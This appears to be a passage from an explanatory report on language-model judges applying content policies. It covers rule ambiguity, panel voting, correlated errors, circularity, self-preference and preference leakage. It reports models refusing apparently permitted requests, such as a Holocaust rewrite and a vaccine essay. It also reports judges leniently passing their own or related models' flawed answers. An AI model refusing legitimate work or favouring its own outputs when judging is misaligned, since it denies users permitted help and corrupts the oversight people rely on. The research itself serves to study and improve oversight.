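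The judges flagged all five answers on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where OpenAI's own models disagreed strongly. Five different answers should be more likely than five similar ones to include an acceptable one, so if all five fail, the Spec may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping seemed to break a safety rule and refusing seemed to break the instruction to "assume best intentions".

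The judges also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 agreed with Gemini on 76.8%. Average agreement was therefore about 72.2%. With an average flag rate of 40%, chance alone would produce 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, so

κ = (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

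This matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues report for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The agreement rates also imply that the judges were unanimous on only about three in five responses.

Claude had a higher flag rate, but individual disputes do not suggest that it was simply stricter. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. Claude objected that leaving out established science sacrificed accuracy, while o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. When another model gave a simplified example of how a bank assesses loans, Claude approved and o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. A third user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model refused. Gemini thought the refusal was right,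 but Claude thought the Spec allowed users to have their own material rewritten.

After checking the disputes, the researchers concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than from oversight. In the curriculum case, for example, a duty to be factual might or might not cover deliberate omissions.

The figures do not show how often the Spec is ambiguous in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to bring values into conflict. They also describe a version of the Spec from before October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised it around five values and retired much of its detailed style guidance, as the company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

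### Principles without instructions for combining them

A policy can also be ambiguous because it lists several principles without explaining how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. A language model drafted a list of principles that might explain the choices, and the researchers applied the list in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked the better answer. In the other, a model voted for an answer under each principle separately, and the majority decided.

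The two methods agreed 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is the 73% that Dong and colleagues cite, so their figure measures agreement between two ways of combining principles, not between two readers. A majority vote gives every applicable principle the same weight, while a model that reads the whole list can weight the principles differently, and the list includes no instructions for doing so.

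Clifford and colleagues also compared different models. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. But two runs of the same model agreed only 80.5% of the time, so about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models would have appeared without changing the model.

### When disagreement is only error

A model that changes its verdict on a second run may be making random mistakes, or it may have no good reason to choose either answer, like DELTA's undecided rater. Items with a clear answer can help distinguish the two cases, because a competent judge should give the same verdict on them every time.

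Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran such a test. The model judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then called the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three people certified that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions and burden of proof, among other things. The researchers counted an item as clear if its human labels were the same under both a strict and a lenient standard.

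For four small, cheap judges, rewording the policy changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, beyond the changes from running the same prompt again. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts in the study were on clear items under wording that meant the same thing. In one case, a judge called an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe, then called it safe when the exceptions came first, though none of them applied.

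A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, did better. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than a rerun did, but 31% of the verdict changes were still on clear items under equivalent wording.

Different judges also changed their verdicts on different items. A panel of these judges would therefore split on some items only because one member had made a mistake, and its disagreement would exaggerate the policy's ambiguity. A team can allow for this by running the same panel on items that experts consider clear and treating the disagreement there as a baseline.

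Not all of the disagreement is noise, though, because the judges were clearly responding to what the policy said. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

Errors in human judgments are harder to identify when nobody knows which policy people were following. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles were in consensus if at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other. They conflicted if they favoured different answers, and were indifferent if none favoured either. Conflict or indifference leaves room for judgment, but Buyl and colleagues called choices against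 a consensus arbitrary. People made such choices 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time for general preferences in Peking University's.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. That seems too harsh, because the people choosing had no full text to misread. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, and the researchers borrowed their 21 from a separate project. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles favoured. Its own choices between the answers went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it had defined that consensus. The 28.9% therefore mixes careless choices, GPT-4o's errors and choices made for reasons the 21 principles left out.

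### When agreement hides ambiguity

Agreement can also mislead. The equality rule divided the five models more than any of the other 55 rules did. But He and colleagues also measured ambiguity with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they told to read each rule in 12 different ways, and there the equality rule was the most stable of all 56, with an entropy of at most 0.03. A company that had tested its policy only on that model would have concluded that this rule was its clearest.

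The 12 instructions made one model imitate different readers, but they may not have changed its basic assumptions about the rule, such as whether an answer that never mentions equality complies. Separate models can also share an assumption, and then a whole panel will agree on an item that people would dispute.

In a similar case from the Model Spec study, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged the refusals because the Spec tells models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues saw a conflict between that instruction and the duty to be accurate. The models had all resolved it the same way, so their agreement did not mean that the Spec was clear.

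*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in court. When a judge asks a language model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term, the model may present one reading as fact and push aside the rival readings at issue in the case.

High disagreement is stronger evidence that a rule is ambiguous than low disagreement is that it is clear. If a panel of model judges splits far more often on a rule than on clear items, someone should examine the rule. If the panel agrees, the rule may still be ambiguous, and a team needs to have different models or people apply it to find out.

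### Clarifying a rule or replacing it

A team that has found an ambiguous rule can tell interpreters how to read it or rewrite the text, and He et al. tried both.

The first remedy was to give all five models the same reading instruction, taken from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words and ignoring their purpose, following the purpose, or treating anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. The third instruction lowered the equality rule's entropy from 0.81 to 0.55, while following the purpose lowered it only to 0.75. For a rule about preferring human control, the third instruction lowered entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but following the purpose raised it slightly, to 0.66.

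No instruction worked best for every rule, so a team would have to choose one for each. That choice also affects the labels, since the europoor comment probably violates the wording of a ban on slurs but not its purpose.

For the second remedy, a small language model proposed new wordings. Qwen2.5-32B applied each one in the 12 different ways, and the researchers kept wordings that brought its verdicts closer together. In one version of the method, they trained the small model with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for changing few characters. The results on 5,000 new conversations were striking:

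| Subject of the rule | Original: a response must | Rewrite: a response must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

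The torture rule, for example, became clearer partly because the rewrite dropped a requirement. A soup recipe neither opposes torture nor promotes it, so the original wording leaves its status unclear, while the new wording plainly allows it. The rule's author would probably welcome that change. But the original also seems to require a chatbot to include some criticism when it describes medieval torture, and the rewrite does not.

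Seven people compared the old and new wordings, scoring each rewrite 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The torture rewrite averaged 0.43. The version of the method that used only prompting did much worse. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand that every response include a song or rhyme teaching positive behaviour, and that rewrite averaged −0.86.

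A stricter check would be to relabel items that were already clear. If their labels stay the same and labelers now agree on the disputed items, the rewrite has clarified the rule, but if the clear items change, it has replaced at least part of the rule. Suppose the subreddit rewrote its racism rule as "No words from the attached list of slurs." Moderators would agree almost perfectly, so the drop in entropy would suggest a large improvement, even though the comment about thefts beginning "when those families moved in" would now be allowed.

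There is also little evidence that the rewrites would help other readers. The near-zero entropies come from one model reading each rule in 12 ways, the same method that missed the dispute over the equality rule. Clifford and colleagues found that refining their principles raised agreement between the two ways of combining them from 73.4% to 78.4%. But agreement between different models hardly changed, and the principles predicted people's choices only about one percentage point better when a model applied the whole list.

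Even a rewrite that preserves the ruling on every clear item must still settle the disputed ones, and measuring agreement doesn't show which way to settle them. The subreddit could add "including words that people use about themselves" to its ban on slurs, or "except words that people use about themselves". Either would end the disagreement over the europoor comment and bring entropy close to 0, but with opposite results. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a rewrite matches what the rule's author intended, and say that people should review it.

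## How much a panel of models adds to a single model

A company that doesn't trust a single model judge with boundary cases can use a panel instead. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, takes its verdicts on chatbot responses from a vote of three language models, two of them made by Mistral. Every extra judge costs money, and how much it improves the labels depends mostly on whether its mistakes differ from those of the other judges.

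### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

If three judges are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6%. With nine such judges, it would be right on 98%. But if the three judges always give the same label, the majority is right on 80% of items, the same as a single judge.

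The theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A judge that is right on 80% of all items can still be wrong on most items of one kind, such as comments that contain a slur but attack nobody. Suppose 25 of every 100 items mislead the judges in this way, each judge is right on 35% of those and 95% of the rest, and the judges err independently within each group.

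| Panel | Plain items | Misleading items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Three judges | 99.3% | 28.2% | 81.5% |
| Nine judges | over 99.9% | 17.2% | 79.3% |

A panel of three judges scores 1.5 points higher than a single judge, and a panel of nine scores slightly lower than a single judge. If all items were alike, the theorem would predict a gain of 9.6 points for the panel of three.

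### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two judges' errors, written φ, measures how strongly they tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. In the invented example, two judges who are each wrong on 20% of items are both wrong on 10.75%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Dividing the difference, 0.0675, by 0.2 × 0.8 gives φ ≈ 0.42.

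A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish turns this correlation into a number of votes. Averaging over k voters reduces random variation, but less so if the voters err together. The reduction is the same as one would get from

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters, where φ is the average over all pairs. With φ = 0.39, three judges supply 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) ≈ 1.7 effective votes, and nine supply 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. No panel with that correlation can exceed 1/φ ≈ 2.6, however many judges join it.

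The effective number of votes measures redundancy, so it does not directly predict accuracy. In the invented example, the nine judges have about 2.1 effective votes, but their majority is less accurate than one judge.

### Nine judges and 100 people

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured it on a panel of nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

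Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on two other tasks, choosing the more plausible of two explanations and picking the better of two chatbot answers. The chatbot data came with its own answer key.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
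| More plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel was more accurate than its best member only on the main set, by two items in a thousand. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error rates that voted independently on items of similar difficulty. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time on the main set, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel. Six of the nine real judges lowered the panel's accuracy, which rose when any one of them was removed.

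The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main set, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Using models from different companies did not fix this. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

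Other remedies also failed. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers and adding randomness to the output left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical errors and correcting for them, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

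### How far this applies to content policies

None of Kohli's tasks involved applying a written policy, and the answer key for the sentence pairs is doubtful on the pairs that resemble boundary cases. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs in the main set, but 36 of those were among the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

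Doubts about the answer key explain only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Human labels were less redundant, with ten drawn at random for each item worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task. That comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key was the majority human label.

The models were also a generation or more old. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test with more than three times as many models, most of them newer. The 32 models came from ten companies and included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the two kinds of sentence pairs and the choice of explanations, the 32 judges still supplied only between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

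Li and colleagues then ran a test closer to content moderation, in which they asked a different panel of 32 models whether each of 1,000 comments from news sites was toxic. At least 50 people had rated each comment, and the researchers chose equal numbers from five bands, ranging from comments that almost nobody called toxic to those that almost everybody did. The panel had 1.68 effective votes. The raters judged toxicity in general, without a rulebook, so a detailed policy could produce a different figure. Such a policy might reduce shared errors by settling points on which the models would otherwise make the same guess, but it might also add some if its wording misleads every model in the same way.

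### Why models from different companies err alike

Shared errors are also common outside judging tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

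Chance is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent guessers would tend to pick the same ones. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models look wrong together. But the comparison between models is harder to dismiss. On the first leaderboard, a pair's match rate was about 2 points higher when the models shared a developer, and more than 5 points higher when one of them was more accurate by one standard deviation. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

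This complicates assembling a panel, since the obvious approach is to take the most capable model from each company. The likely cause is that the companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, though Kim and colleagues did not test that directly.

When a content policy has only two labels, "violates" and "does not violate", two judges that are both wrong about an item always give it the same label. The useful measure is therefore φ, which shows how often the judges are wrong on the same items.

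Running one model several times adds even less than mixing models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model. The smallest Qwen3 model tested picked the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Models from different families given the same prompt did not make independent errors either.

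### Evidence in favour of panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized replacing one large judge with several small ones. At the time, researchers usually had GPT-4 grade other models' answers. Verga and colleagues instead combined three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, at about a seventh of the price. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. On three sets of questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4.

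Part of that lead came from GPT-4's prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink, its score on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel beat its own best member by only 0.014 at most on two sets and scored slightly below it on the third. The experiment showed that three cheap models could beat one expensive model, but not that voting beats the best available judge.

Panels have also done well on safety questions. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that in every category, every panel it tested agreed with people better than the individual models did, or nearly as well as the best of them. Irrelevant features, such as an apology in the answer or the order of the answers, also affected the best panel less, but they still had some effect.

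Pinterest's results are the most relevant, because its judges apply real content policies and are scored against policy experts' answers. In an appendix, Dobi and colleagues compare single models with majority votes of three models and of three human reviewers in two policy areas. They do not list the panel's members, but their description fits the three models below. The figures are percentage-point differences from one trained, non-expert human reviewer. F1 is a combined score that rewards catching violations and penalises flagging permitted items.

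| Rater | Area A: violations caught | Area A: false positive rate | Area A: F1 | Area B: violations caught | Area B: false positive rate | Area B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Average of these three | −6.0 | −0.7 | −4.1 | −1.1 | +1.7 | −2.1 |
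| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Majority of three humans | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 | +2.7 |

In both areas, the panel caught more violations than its average member and wrongly flagged fewer permitted items. A single model can usually improve one of these rates only by worsening the other, for example by becoming stricter. The panel improved both because the models' mistakes partly cancelled out. The panel still scored slightly below one human reviewer on F1, and well below three reviewers.

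Gemini alone beat the panel on F1 in both areas, but its false positive rate was 6 points higher in area A and about 3 points higher in area B. The panel is the better choice when Pinterest is measuring prevalence, where false positives do the most damage. A team looking for posts to send to human reviewers might prefer Gemini because it misses fewer violations.

### Better than the average member, seldom better than the best

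Kohli's results and Pinterest's are compatible. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one judge makes but keeps a mistake that most judges share. Suppose three judges label 100 comments. The first two wrongly remove the same ten comments that quote a slur to criticise it, and each makes five other mistakes. The third judge labels those ten correctly but makes seven mistakes elsewhere. Apart from the ten quotations, no two judges are wrong about the same comment.

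The judges make 15, 15 and 7 mistakes, an average of about 12. The majority vote makes 10, because it corrects all 17 mistakes that only one judge made and none of the shared ones. Switching to the panel would therefore reduce mistakes for a company that had been using the first judge but increase them for one that had been using the third.

The same pattern appears in labels for political posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models label posts on X about the 2024 US election. For 1,000 of the posts, they compared the models' labels with the majority label from three paid annotators. The figures are kappas with that human majority.

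| Label | Average single model | Average three-model majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Majority votes of five models agreed with people slightly less than majority votes of three. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. There, the majority vote of eight judges was about as accurate as the best single judge, with 47.9% against 48.1% in one comparison and 50.4% against 50.3% in the other. A small model trained on human preferences beat the panel.

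Choosing the best single judge requires a golden set of trusted labels, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on the next. In Kohli's study, an Alibaba model did best on the main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. If a company has no golden set for a new policy, it can't tell which models are best and worst at applying it, and a panel protects it from picking the worst. A company with a good golden set can test the candidates and may find that one model is both cheaper and more accurate than the panel's vote.

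A golden set can also help a company build a better panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The added models were less accurate than the ones they replaced, but they made different mistakes from the rest of the panel. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

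### What happens to a minority reading

On a boundary case, the outvoted judge may have read the rule reasonably. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of reading the subreddit's racism rule as allowing people to mock themselves. A single judge would allow about 30 of every 100 comments like the europoor one. Three independent judges voting by majority would allow about 22, and nine would allow about 10.

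The panel adopts the minority reading even less often if that reading always comes from the same model. If one judge in three always allows self-mockery and the other two never do, the panel allows none of the 100 comments. The company's records then show a consistent policy against self-mockery, although a third of the votes on each comment were to allow it.

That is harmless when the outvoted judge has misunderstood the comment, but judges can also disagree about what matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose the better of two chatbot answers in about 50,000 pairs, and separately to compare the answers on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two answers about home workouts, differing over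 whether specificity or insight should count for more. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

Not every split is of this kind, since agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2% when the judges preferred different answers. Judges also have more freedom when choosing an answer than when applying a policy. But model judges could split over the europoor comment in the same way, if they all recognised both the contemptuous word and the joke at the writer's own expense but weighed them differently. The policy's writers would want to know about that disagreement, and a majority label does not record it.

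A vote on labels can even produce a verdict whose every ground most of the panel rejects. The subreddit's rule forbids both slurs and attacks on people for their origin, so either is enough for a violation. Three judges might read the europoor comment like this:

| Judge | Is it a slur? | Is it an attack? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | No | Does not violate |
| Second | Yes | No | Violates |
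| Third | No | Yes | Violates |
| Majority | No | No | Violates |

The panel votes two to one to remove the comment. Two of the three judges think it contains no slur, and two think it attacks nobody, so whichever reason the subreddit gives the writer for the removal, most of the panel disagrees with it.

A company can keep more of this information by storing each judge's vote and reason. *Aegis2.0* does this in part. It uses a majority vote to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but lists every category of harm that any of the three models named.

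Stored votes are still a poor guide to how people would divide. In Kohli's main test, matching the human split would have required changing about 19% of the panel's votes on the items that divided people least, and about 35% on the items that divided them most. Li and colleagues found that on the toxic comments, the split among 32 models was closer to the full human split than one randomly chosen person's label would be, but not as close as two people's labels. A company that sends only split votes to human reviewers would therefore miss comments that divide people but not the models.

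## Circularity when related models write the labels and are scored against them

When most of a panel's judges share an error, their vote turns the error into a label. If a company then uses that label as the correct answer in a test, any other model that makes the same error gets credit for it. This is circularity, which means scoring a model against labels that it, or a model with the same errors, helped to produce. It can arise in four ways, which distort different scores.

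| Situation | What is circular | Which score it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| A judge marks its own answers | One model writes the answer and decides whether it is good | The judge's own score compared with its rivals' |
| A judge marks a model that learned from its answers | The student has picked up habits that the judge rewards | The student's score |
| A company trains and tests a classifier on one panel's labels | The classifier learns the panel's errors, and the test counts them as correct | The classifier's reported accuracy |
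| Models write a benchmark's labels | The answer key contains the models' errors | The score of everyone who takes the test, including people |

AI developers face all four, because they may use a model judge to check whether their own chatbot's answers follow their policy. For a platform that moderates its users' posts, the last two are greater risks than the first two.

### How the less accurate classifier can win

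Suppose a panel labels 1,000 boundary cases and gets 200 wrong by the policy writers' standard. The company then scores two candidates for a cheaper classifier against the panel's labels. The first is built on a model related to the panel's judges and also gets 200 cases wrong, including 150 that the panel also got wrong. The second is unrelated to the judges and gets 100 wrong, independently of the panel.

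With only two labels, a classifier also agrees with the panel whenever both are wrong.

| | Related classifier | Unrelated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and panel both right | 750 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 20 |
| Only the panel wrong | 50 | 180 |
| Only the classifier wrong | 50 | 80 |
| Agreement with the panel | 90% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The company would choose the classifier that makes twice as many mistakes. Even a perfect classifier would score lower, at 80%, because it would disagree with the panel on all 200 of the panel's errors.

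If the panel is wrong on a share p of cases, the classifier on a share c, and both on a share b, then

agreement = 1 − p − c + 2b.

For the related classifier this is 0.6 + 2b, which exceeds 74% once the two share more than 70 errors. They would share 40 by chance, so a fairly weak tendency to err on the same items is enough to reverse the ranking.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each model is right or wrong. Error consistency with the panel is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69 for the related classifier and 0 for the unrelated one. The company could use this measure to detect the shared errors, but it would need the true accuracies, which it cannot get from the panel's labels.

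Goel and colleagues also found a case in real data where a judge rated a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Nine model judges marked answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, so their accuracy could be checked. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

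The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because writing an answer is a different task from picking one. But all nine judges showed the same pattern, giving higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This need not involve favouritism, since a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will accept that answer from any model.

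### Judges marking their own answers

Favouritism would also involve preferring an answer because the judge wrote it or would have written it that way. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made this idea well known with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models compare news summaries and found that the models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

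However, a model that writes better summaries than its rival should prefer its own, so later researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still exaggerates the bias. A judge that got a question wrong is probably also bad at marking answers to it, and may choose its own answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge chose that just as often.

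Across 37,448 comparisons that repeated four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In the rerun of the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. Each of those tests had fewer than 200 summaries, but they don't support the original finding.

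Some self-preference remained. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias.

A model judge can favor its own outputs even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges yes-or-no questions that a program could also answer, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code would pass a particular test. They then counted how often each judge passed work that had failed. On the coding tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failures. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear bias.

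GPT-5 made few mistakes in judging code despite its ratio of 20. It was the most accurate judge, right on 97% of the criteria. Its own failures might also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest. On the simpler writing instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a statistically significant bias.

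The largest recent effects come from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

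Different measures can give opposite impressions of whether a judge favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 positions higher. This suggests that it scored other models' answers even more harshly.

These rankings show that each judge differs from the others, but not that any judge is wrong, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. A model that favors answers mentioning every exception will write answers like that and then rank them highly. A developer's model could also apply the same mistaken reading of a policy when it answers a request and when it judges the answer.

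In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in a test much closer to a content policy. Their benchmark has 500 requests that put children at risk, and a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decides whether each chatbot's response is acceptable. With each judge's strictness and each chatbot's quality accounted for, the odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower if the response came from a model in the judge's own family. If an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of flagging a response, a related judge would have about a 23% chance.

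That leniency matters less when the chatbots' failure rates are far apart, and here they ranged from 2.3% to 58%. The two Claude models did best, which could reflect bias because the Claude judge has 70% of the panel's weight. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed that judge, Claude Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one.

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) found almost no self-preference when GPT-4o mini was both judge and candidate on three specialist tasks. Its bias towards itself was +0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, since the study compared only three older candidate models on 40 questions per task.

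These studies suggest that self-preference exists but is much smaller than the early figures implied, and that it varies greatly between judges. It is unlikely to overturn a ranking like *CAREBench*'s, but it could change the order in a close one. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, while the two Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers.

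### Judges marking their students

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then acts as judge, it may favor answers with habits the small model learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. The three larger models then judged the copies' answers against each other.

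The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score was 23.6% when GPT-4o's student was compared with Gemini's. If the two students were otherwise evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did.

The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers:

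| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

Leakage was not universal. Between the students of GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, perhaps because those two teachers reward similar things.

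When the researchers asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so they were not knowingly favoring them. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, because a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Some of these traces were stylistic. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

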